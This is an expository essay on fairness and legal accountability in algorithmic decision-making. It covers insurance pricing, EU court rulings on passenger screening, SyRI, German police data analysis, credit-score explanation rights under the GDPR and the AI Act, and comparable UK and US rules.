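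Accuracy alone does not make a price fair. Until the 1950s, American life insurers included race in their mortality tables on the grounds that Black Americans died sooner on average. That was true, but few people would now defend the practice.

As with a lender's default scores, a price can be accurate for a pool without being accurate for each person in it. Insurers can reduce this problem by making the pools smaller, but only up to a point. An insurer that could predict every accident would charge each driver the cost of her own, so nobody would be insured. Insurers are a long way from predicting that well. The Dutch insurers' association checks every year whether groups of people are becoming uninsurable, and van Bekkum and colleagues report that it had found no evidence of this.

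Some price differences do not follow risk. *A Fair Premium for Loyal Policyholders* (2025), a study by the Dutch financial regulator AFM, covered 47.7 million policies from 18 insurers. It found that nearly half of the insurers took higher profit margins from loyal customers than from new ones without any actuarial justification. Insurers can't defend those prices as accurate, and a customer asked for an extra €54 can't tell whether it reflects her risk or her reluctance to switch.

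But people's sense of what is relevant is also an unreliable guide to risk. In a 2017 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, safer drivers with trackers made 2 to 5% fewer claims than drivers without them, but their average claim cost 3% more. Their total claims cost was therefore between 2% lower and 1% higher. Banning every rule that customers find illogical would remove some accurate rules and keep some that predict very little.

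### Groups that have no name

Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, argues that the law should protect people from some of these practices even when no protected group is involved. Models sort people into what she calls algorithmic groups. Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others make no sense to people, such as everyone who moves a mouse in a certain way or uses certain words at a certain rate.

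Discrimination law rarely helps people whom an algorithm groups by such traits. The EU's Court of Justice has refused to add obesity or chronic illness to the protected characteristics, so it is unlikely to add dog ownership. Algorithmic groups also lack most of the features that usually lead the law to protect a group, such as a history of oppression or a shared identity. Claimants normally need to compare themselves with a group that gets better treatment, and often there is no clear group of that kind. Wachter accepts that a model does not regard gamers as inferior in the way that a racist employer regards people of another race.

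She argues that the harm is nevertheless the same. Discrimination law protects access to things like work, housing and credit so that people can plan their lives, and nobody can plan around criteria that they can't know or change. She calls such criteria artificially immutable, because people are as powerless over them as over traits they were born with. Five conditions produce this:

- Opacity: people do not know which group they are in, what defines it or how it affects the decision.
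- Vagueness: people learn that, say, their online behaviour counts, but not what good behaviour would be.
- Instability: the model changes over time or behaves unpredictably, so preparation is useless.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: the data come from things people do without deciding to or noticing, such as eye movements.
- Lack of a social concept: the group corresponds to nothing that people have a word for.

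Telling people about the criteria is not enough, since a job applicant who knows that software is tracking her eyes still can't control how they move. Wachter wants the law to treat artificially immutable traits like other immutable ones, which decision-makers may use only with a good justification. An airline, for example, can justify testing a pilot's eyesight. Good criteria are stable, transparent and ethically acceptable, and have a proven or at least intuitive link to the decision.

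The theory fits hidden groups better than it fits house numbers, which she also cites. Once an insurer publishes its rule about letters in house numbers, the rule is clear and everybody knows who falls under it. People still can't escape it, because moving house is expensive. The best objection to the rule is that it has no proven or intuitive link to accidents. Car colour, the earlier example, has a proven link, and a buyer can choose another colour, so it might pass her test even though the Dutch respondents rated the fairness of using colour at 1.6.

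Requiring that people be able to control the traits they are judged on would also rule out many true patterns. If a lender announces that buying radishes improves a credit score, applicants will buy radishes, and buying them will stop predicting repayment. A discount for careful driving doesn't have this problem, because drivers who change their behaviour to get it should have fewer accidents. Applied strictly, the requirement would forbid life insurers to ask about age. Its effect therefore depends largely on the exceptions, which Wachter leaves to be settled case by case.

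### A right to reasonable inferences

Parliaments could ban the use of objectionable traits one at a time, as Dutch politicians have considered doing for income. Van Bekkum told Radboud University that such bans would not fix the underlying problem, because an algorithm will always find other traits. A more general rule might work better.

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, proposed one in 2019. European data protection law gives people some control over the data that organisations collect about them, but little over what organisations conclude from it. The EU's Court of Justice has held that this law is not meant to ensure that decisions are accurate. The proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences, which either invade privacy or damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, an organisation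 would have to show:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for it;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could afterwards challenge inferences they consider unreasonable. Unlike the Zootopia ruling, the right would not depend on harm to a protected group.

Suppose the right applied to car insurance. Past claims would show whether letters in house numbers reliably predict risk. To show relevance, the insurer might say that people in flats more often park on the street, where thieves can get at their cars. A customer could then ask why the insurer doesn't ask people where they park, and one with a locked garage could show that the reasoning doesn't apply to her. If it asked about parking instead, the insurer would keep most of the accuracy and have a rule that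 people can understand and dispute.

The radish rule is harder, because the lender can show that it is reliable but has no argument that it is relevant. If "relevant" means that somebody must know the mechanism, the right forbids the use of a true and useful pattern. If predicting well is enough, requiring relevance adds nothing to requiring reliability. The organisation would be the first to judge its own practice, and a regulator or court would normally hear of it only if somebody complained. Wachter and Mittelstadt also accept that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets and the freedom to run a business.

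Public opinion could help decide what is reasonable, but Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues warn against simply following it. Many people dislike paying taxes, and a practice can be wrong even if most people approve of it.

A more basic objection is that people have no right to control what others infer. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses the principle that someone who waives privacy over some information also waives it over whatever follows from it. If so, a customer who gives her address has no privacy complaint about what the insurer infers from it. Müller's point about informed consent counts against this, since people can hardly waive privacy over what they could not foresee. And the customer at 11B may not mind what the insurer believes about her, but object to having to pay for it.

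### More than one way to compute a person

The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt has a different worry, that people may lose the ability to dispute what a model infers about them. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Hildebrandt (2019) argues that anyone's behaviour can be computed in several ways, each of which yields a different identity, not that people have an inner core that computers can't reach. For example, two equally accurate rules gave opposite predictions for the same 19-year-old man in the Florida crime records.

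On her account, people form their sense of themselves partly by responding to how others see them. Ordinary language is ambiguous, which leaves people more room to disagree with a description than with a score. A score can shape someone's life even if it is wrong, because institutions act on it. A driver whose insurer wrongly considers her reckless may have to give up her car, and then she cannot show that she drives well.

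Hildebrandt proposes "agonistic machine learning", in which the people a model will affect learn how such models work and help design it. They could dispute, for example, what it should predict and which data it should use. Policyholders could argue about the use of house numbers before an insurer trains its model. This approach would not forbid any pattern in advance, so it risks losing fewer useful patterns than a strict rule about control or relevance would.

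It is less clear who should take part. People with a letter in their house number are unlikely to have organised, and a group that a model creates does not exist until the model is trained. An insurer could invite a random sample of its customers, but the majority might then vote for rules that favour them. In the earlier example, 900 drivers save €6 each if the other 100 pay €54 more. The Dutch survey gives some reason to think they wouldn't all vote this way, since most respondents presumably had no letter in their own house number and still considered the surcharge unfair.

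## The EU court's limits on self-learning systems for screening air passengers

An odd pattern may lead an insurer to overcharge a customer, or the police to stop and question an innocent person. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2022) decided how far the police may rely on software to pick out suspects among air passengers.

### How the screening works

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send their booking records for flights between the EU and other countries to a special police unit, called a passenger information unit. The records include names, travel dates, routes, contact and payment details, baggage, and who checked in under the same reservation. The judges noted that these facts together can reveal people's relationships, finances, eating habits or health.

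The unit runs two automated checks on every passenger before the flight arrives or leaves, whether or not anything suggests that the passenger is dangerous. One check compares the bookings with databases, such as lists of wanted people. The other applies "pre-determined criteria", which are supposed to find terrorists and serious criminals whom the police do not know about yet. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger who takes a route popular with drug traffickers, buys the ticket at the last moment and pays in cash. (PNR stands for passenger name record, the airline's file on a booking.)

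Anyone can read such a rule and see why the police chose it. Machine learning might find much stranger rules. Gerards imagines a model that links terrorism to a combination of late booking, searching online for information about planes, frequent visits to the airport toilet and messages in a certain language.

### Why the Court ruled out self-learning systems

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law on passenger data, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU judges whether the directive was valid. They upheld it but interpreted it narrowly. In paragraph 194 of the judgment, they held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or how much each one counts, "without human intervention or review".

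In paragraph 195, the court gives a reason that does not depend on the directive's wording. Because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to find out why a program flagged a passenger. The staff who check each flag would then have no reasons to assess, which could make their check pointless. The passenger might also lose the right to an effective remedy, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees, because she could not show that the program had discriminated against her.

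For example, if the police question a woman because she paid cash for a last-minute ticket, she can explain that the bank had blocked her card, and her lawyer can argue that the rule that flagged her mainly catches people of one ethnic group. If an inscrutable model had flagged her, she and her lawyer would be no better able to challenge the decision than a loan applicant refused because of an uninterpretable pattern.

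### Why most flags are wrong

Another problem, which readable criteria don't solve, is that serious offenders are very rare among passengers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 out of a million passengers are offenders, and that the system flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else.

| | Offenders | Other passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

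Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, or about 0.9%. In general,

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of passengers who are offenders, s is the share of offenders whom the system flags, and f is the share of other passengers whom it flags. Catching every offender would raise the result only to about 1%. To improve it much, the system has to flag fewer innocent people.

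According to the judgment, staff found that at least five out of six people whom the automated checks identified in 2018 and 2019 were incorrect matches. To get even one flag in six right in the example, the system could flag only 450 innocent passengers, or about one in 2,200.

The real figure combines both checks, so it doesn't show how well the criteria work on their own. Some of the errors may involve people who share a name with someone on a wanted list. The remaining matches were not necessarily all offenders, since the staff only decided that they deserved a closer look. Nobody knows how many offenders the checks missed.

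The judges accepted that so many errors limit the system's usefulness, but pointed out that it had already identified some dangerous passengers. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula object in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the judges never said how many false flags would be too many, and did not address the problem of rare offenders, although it came up at the hearing.

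### What the Court required

Paragraphs 199 to 212 of the judgment set out safeguards for the screening that remains lawful. They build on the directive's ban on criteria based on race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and similar traits. The judges extended this ban to neutral criteria that disproportionately disadvantage people with those traits.

- Relevant conduct: the criteria may draw on what people do when they prepare for and take a flight, if experience suggests that such conduct may indicate involvement in terrorism or serious crime.
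- Both sides: the criteria must take account of circumstances that count in a person's favour as well as those that count against them.
- Regular updates: the authorities must review the criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false flags.
- Individual review: staff must check every flag themselves, under clear rules and objective criteria. They may not pass it on if they find no grounds for reasonable suspicion, or have reason to believe the result is discriminatory.
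- Records: the unit must document the processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- Human decisions: the authorities may not take a decision that seriously affects someone on the basis of the automated result alone. If the human reviewer disagrees with the program, the reviewer's conclusion takes priority.
- Understanding: the person must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at this stage.
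- Access in court: the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. So must the person concerned, except in cases involving threats to state security.
- Supervision: the unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national regulator may inspect them.

These rights are of little use to people who do not know that the system flagged them. Thönnes and Vavoula think the judgment implies that the authorities must tell people about flags that are upheld after human review, but neither the directive nor most national laws expressly require this.

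### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The Court held that the usefulness of the whole system essentially depends on human review. Gerards doubts that human review will prevent discrimination. Officials who write criteria from experience can rely on stereotypes too, and she sees no clear reason to expect their profiles to produce fewer errors or be more transparent than those of a self-learning system. She prefers the Court's procedural safeguards, and wishes the judges had required developers to build protection against discrimination into a model's training and to check its output.

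She is right that a police officer's hunch can be as hard to examine as a model, but a written criterion is easier to examine than either, even if the person who wrote it was prejudiced. A lawyer can read a rule about a particular route and ask which passengers usually take it.

In 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected most of the program's matches, so they do not simply approve whatever it suggests. The results don't show whether they rejected the right ones. Thönnes and Vavoula describe two ways reviewers can fail. They can rely too much on a computer's advice (automation bias), or follow it when it fits what they already believe (selective adherence). An official who distrusts a certain minority might carefully clear other passengers but accept flags against members of that group. The program and the reviewer would then seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

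An experiment on hiring and lending suggests that this concern is serious. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, which matters especially for border checks. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough and may perpetuate discrimination.

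Police staff may behave differently from bankers, and the Court requires them to follow written review criteria. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that a person will notice when a program is unfair. The EU's data protection supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025), lists several other assumptions it considers mistaken, including that operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system.

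Review works best when the reviewer has evidence that does not come from the program, such as a biopsy in cancer screening. A passport number can show that a passenger is not the wanted man who shares his name, but no test shows that someone is not planning a crime. The reviewer can at least ask whether a readable rule makes sense in this case, but if the flag comes from a model she cannot interpret, she has to investigate the passenger from scratch. In the illustration, reviewers who spent half an hour on each flag would need about 5,000 hours and would find at most 90 offenders.

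Auditors could look for selective adherence by comparing how often reviewers clear people from different ethnic groups. But the directive forbids processing passenger data that reveal ethnic origin, so auditors would need another source for that information.

### Whether a fixed model escapes the ban

Engineers can train a model, test it and then keep its weights fixed. Paragraph 194, read literally, does not forbid such a model, because its criteria no longer change. But paragraph 195 is about opacity, and fixing the weights does not make a neural network easier to understand.

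A system can also change its own criteria and remain easy to understand. Suppose a program identifies every night the three routes drug couriers have used most in the past month, and flags last-minute tickets on those routes. Paragraph 194 seems to forbid this program because it changes its criteria without human review, even though anyone could read the current list.

Gerards calls the Court's wording ambiguous. She thinks it seems to allow machine learning for setting criteria, but only under very strict conditions. Thönnes and Vavoula also consider the scope of the ban debatable. In a 2023 judgment on police data analysis, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cited paragraph 195 when it discussed self-learning systems. But it added that users and the people affected can also be largely unable to scrutinize rigidly programmed systems.

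One clear advantage of keeping a model fixed is that experts can still test the version that flagged a passenger, which they can't do if the system has since changed and nobody kept a copy.

A fixed model becomes outdated as criminals change their habits, and the Court requires regular updates. Engineers might retrain the model every few months and ask officials to approve each new version. The officials could measure its error rate but might not be able to say which patterns it flags. It is unclear whether the Court would accept their approval as human review.

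The ban in paragraph 194 therefore probably does not cover a fixed model that people cannot interpret, but such a model would have difficulty meeting the other requirements. Officials must help passengers understand how the criteria work, and judges must be able to examine those criteria. A list of 60,200 weights would hardly be enough for either purpose.

The police could instead use a model to suggest patterns and let officials turn some of them into written rules. These rules would be pre-determined and readable, but they might still be nonintuitive. Suppose officials adopted a rule about frequent visits to the airport toilet because a model had linked such visits to terrorism. They would need to show that the rule picks out people they could reasonably suspect, and to say what would count in a traveller's favour. Both are hard if nobody knows why the pattern holds.

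### A secret fraud model in the Netherlands

Two years before the passenger-data judgment, The Hague District Court (2020) struck down the law behind SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. SyRI linked government files containing up to 17 categories of data and produced reports on people it rated as high-risk. The State said SyRI used a simple decision tree. Each warning sign added points, with rarer signs adding more, and a score above a fixed threshold counted as a possible sign of fraud.

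The judges could not check this description because the State refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour if they knew the warning signs. The authorities could keep a report on someone for two years without telling them. They had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas, and the judges saw a risk that it would make biased links, for example to an immigrant background. Staff checked the results for errors, but the judges considered this insufficient, partly because the State also kept secret how staff made the final selection.

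If the State's description was accurate, SyRI was secret but not inscrutable, much like COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted COMPAS with warnings, and Loomis had at least seen his scores. The Dutch judges, however, found that the SyRI law violated the right to private life, partly because it was hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report.

The Dutch ruling does not forbid governments from linking files to search for fraud. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify this, and suggested that other legal safeguards might make up for a lack of insight into the model. The government did not appeal, according to the campaign group Privacy First.

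### Police data analysis in Germany

The German judgment of February 2023 concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link their databases and search them automatically to prevent serious crimes. Police in Hesse ran such searches thousands of times a year, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), while Hamburg had not yet used its power. Hesse's data included records of witnesses, people who had filed complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. The state's interior ministry told the judges that, to the police, nobody in the records was "uninvolved".

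The judges held that both laws violated people's right to control the use of their personal data. They declared the Hamburg provision void and let Hesse keep its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest. They did not reject automated analysis in general, but under their approach the police need stronger grounds for using a method the more it reveals about people and the harder it is to check.

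The police may use the most intrusive methods only when specific facts, not just general experience, point to an identifiable danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. The facts must indicate what kind of incident might happen and who might be involved. To allow analysis before there is such a danger, lawmakers must limit the data and methods and expressly exclude self-learning systems. In other police work, self-learning systems need special procedural safeguards.

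The strict German standard protects people in a way that the EU judgment does not. Passenger screening starts with everyone and uses the criteria to decide whom to suspect. Under the German standard, the police must already have a concrete reason to act before they run the analysis, so an unexplained statistical pattern cannot be their only ground for starting an investigation. However, they may miss dangerous people about whom they have no other evidence.

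### New laws and rulings up to 2026

Germany's federal and state governments responded to the 2023 judgment with many new laws. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) reports that two of these laws already face constitutional complaints. Bills before the federal parliament would extend automated analysis to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) criticises the bills for leaving important questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

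Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools will usually count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, but that the constitutional limits are in many respects still unclear. Passenger screening is also expanding. New EU rules on sharing passenger data with Iceland and Switzerland apply from December 1, 2026 (Nandkeolyar, 2026, *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland*).

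The EU's Court of Justice has also developed the right to know the grounds for a decision in cases that do not involve algorithms. In the 2013 case *ZZ*, which the passenger-data judgment cites, it held that a person must be told the essence of the grounds even when national security is at stake. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) describes a new ruling that reinforces this right in a Hungarian case. When Hungary's security agencies classify a foreigner as a threat, neither the person nor the immigration authority learns why, although the authority must follow the agencies' opinion. Judges can see the secret file, but that doesn't help the person to answer it. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that has fought this system for years.

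In such cases, somebody in the security agency knows the reasons and could summarise them. If the agency relied on a model that humans cannot interpret, its own staff might not know the essence of the grounds, and an order to disclose it would not be enough to obtain a reason.

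## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

Credit-scoring companies, like security agencies, have often kept their reasons secret. The companies do this because they regard their formulas as trade secrets. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice limited this practice in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract.

### A score that did not match the refusal

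A mobile phone operator turned down the customer, known only as CK, because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her how it had reached this result. The company went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect.

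It lost in October 2019. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The 2019 ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again. This time the judges appointed an expert, who thought the company had to give her at least:

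- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the company's account. She had good reason to check, because the information the company had sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the company had actually assessed her as unable to afford €10 a month.

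An invented example shows why "equal weighting" is so little help. Suppose a company rates a person's age, job, address and number of recent moves from 0 to 100, takes the average, and requires at least 50. A customer with ratings of 80, 60, 20 and 30 has an average of 47.5 and fails. If she knows only that the four factors count equally, she can't tell which one lowered her average most. The four ratings would show her that it was her address, and that a rating of 30 for it would have been enough. She could then check whether the company has her current address, or argue that the address ratings disadvantage an ethnic group.

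### What the Court of Justice required

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain automated decisions and give their point of view. The CJEU reasoned that people can't fully use these rights unless they understand the reasons for the decision. It therefore held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and how it produced the result in their case.

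The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, this means the company must explain to CK the assessment that led to the refusal, even though it had reported a different result to her.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation and disagree about how much it helps.

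A short, clear explanation can still be false, so CK needed a way to check what the company told her. The expert's list would have provided one, but the company could object that the list revealed its trade secret and other people's data. The Court ruled that if a company considers some of the information protected, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

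This compromise creates no general duty to disclose the algorithm, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing notes (Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). But it goes further than the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in the COMPAS case, where the formula stayed secret even from the judges.

The case also shows how slowly the right can work. More than five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the EU judgment, and the dispute then had to go back to Vienna. Other cases may now be quicker. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

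### The dispute over whether the right existed

Rijo traces limits on automated decisions to a 1978 French law that barred judges from assessing someone's behaviour by automated processing alone. An EU directive extended the idea in 1995, and since May 2018 Article 22 of the GDPR has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR also entitled people to an explanation. Article 22 lists three safeguards: human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view, and a chance to contest the decision. An explanation is mentioned only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. Article 15 requires companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean a general description of the system or the reasons for one person's result.

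In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the new law would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi answered in 2017 that it would not. They pointed out that the legislators had left explanation out of the binding list of safeguards, and read Article 15 as covering only how a system works in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

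The Court's reasoning in CK's case is close to that of Selbst and Powles. Wachter and her colleagues were correct that the binding text never uses the word "explanation" for this right, but the judges derived the right from the purpose of Article 15 and cited the recital in support.

### When a score is itself a decision

The company that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the customer. When a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, for the reason. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

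In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. It was the first time they had interpreted Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). They examined three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
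2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low.

The judges also wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation. The bank would owe her one but usually couldn't give it, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

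The ruling applies when the company that receives a score "draws strongly" on it. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another checks such applicants' payslips and accepts 40 of every 100. The score seems to count as a decision at the first bank, but it may not at the second. A credit agency's duties can therefore depend on how its customers use the score, and the agency may not know this.

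If a score counts as a decision, Article 22 forbids it unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Germany had a law on credit scores, but the German court doubted that it was enough, because it regulates how scores are used, not how they are calculated. That law requires the data to be "demonstrably relevant" to the probability according to a recognised statistical method. The lender whose model rewards radish purchases could probably meet this test, since it has years of records showing that the rule works.

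### Four sources of the right in EU law

People in the EU now have several overlapping rights to information about such decisions.

| Source | Whom it covers | What they can get | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People facing a decision with serious effects and no meaningful human involvement | Freedom from such decisions, with three exceptions; under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
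| GDPR, Article 15 | The same people, if they ask | An explanation of the procedure and of the result | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider that a decision based on a high-risk AI system harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026, with some doubt |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumers whose creditworthiness a lender assesses with the help of automated processing | Human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review of the decision | November 2026 |

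The last two rights can apply even if a person took part in the decision. Otherwise, a lender might escape the GDPR's rules by having an employee look at each score. European data protection authorities have said since 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review", but applicants often struggle to find out how much thought the employee gave their case.

The Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, and national laws based on it apply from November 20, 2026. Lenders must tell applicants promptly about a refusal and, where relevant, that they used automated processing. Lenders must also tell applicants about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the result. The directive probably wouldn't help CK, because it doesn't count an ordinary phone contract with monthly payments as credit.

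Article 86 of the AI Act might help her, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, notes that the list excludes systems that detect financial fraud. But a simple formula that people wrote themselves may not count as AI. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, not the one that built it. For CK that could mean the phone operator, which may know no more about the score than the German bank knew about SCHUFA's. The GDPR ruling therefore seems more useful to her.

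### Whether the AI Act's delay reaches Article 86

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 27, on fundamental rights impact assessments, is among the postponed provisions. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they will have to describe:

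- how, for how long and how often they will use it;
- which groups of people it may affect, and how it could harm them;
- who will oversee it;
- what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

They must then notify the national regulator of the results. A lender might discover through such an assessment that its radish rule turns away mostly members of one ethnic group. But the lender would not have to find out why people who buy radishes repay their loans, and Article 27 gives applicants no right to see the assessment. The GDPR already requires a similar assessment, centred on personal data, before an organisation starts to evaluate people extensively by automated means and base serious decisions on the results. The delay does not affect that duty.

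The 2026 amendments also make it easier to look for discrimination. Lenders and other organisations that use AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first consider whether other data would be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Previously, the AI Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The change removes one obstacle for auditors who need to know which group people belong to, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that nobody has to carry out such checks.

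Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments do not change its text. It has applied since August 2, 2026, under the general rule in the amended timetable, which is reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The delay therefore does not formally apply to it, but two other provisions may keep people from relying on it until December 2027.

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could answer that the Act already lists credit scoring, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too.

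The other provision, Article 111, largely exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that companies can also keep selling units of the same type. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. So a credit model from 2025 might stay outside Article 86 for years if nobody redesigns it.

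For many loan applicants this makes little difference, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. It matters more to, for example, a job applicant whom a manager rejects after looking at an AI system's ranking. The GDPR's right may not apply because a human made the decision, and the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover hiring.

### The Uber fine and a proposal to change Article 22

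Data protection authorities can impose large fines for breaking these rules. On August 21, 2026, the Dutch authority announced an €825 million fine against the ride-hailing company Uber for using automated systems to shut out drivers. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the systems could suspend drivers whom they flagged for fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently.

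The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The EDPB's official notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, cites Article 22 and the duty to inform people when a company collects their data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber has appealed and that three earlier Dutch fines against it are also unresolved.

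The case suggests that many violations have little to do with uninterpretable patterns. A low customer rating is an easy reason to state. The authority complained that Uber had neither properly informed the drivers nor had a person review the decisions. Uber could have done both without understanding anything difficult about its software.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. Authorities and judges read the article as a ban on automated decisions, with exceptions, but the new text would present it as permission to make them under certain conditions. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The regulation of July 2026 amended the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR. In October 2026 Rijo still described the existing Article 22, and wrote that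 the Commission had "tried to change" the reading of it as a ban.

### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom has already made a change of this kind. Since February 5, 2026, British companies have been able to make significant automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision, hear their side, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. British courts may consider EU judgments from 2025 but are not bound by them. A British customer in CK's position would therefore have similar rights after a refusal, but the company could automate that refusal more easily.

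American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The official commentary on the rules adds three points:

- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough.
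- The lender must give the real reason even if its link to creditworthiness may not be clear to her. The commentary's example is the age of her car.

Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers refusals based on information from a credit agency. The company must name the agency and, if it used a credit score, disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. If CK had lived in the United States, she should have received this information in a letter, without going to court. But she would have had no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. A list of four factors can also leave out how they combine.

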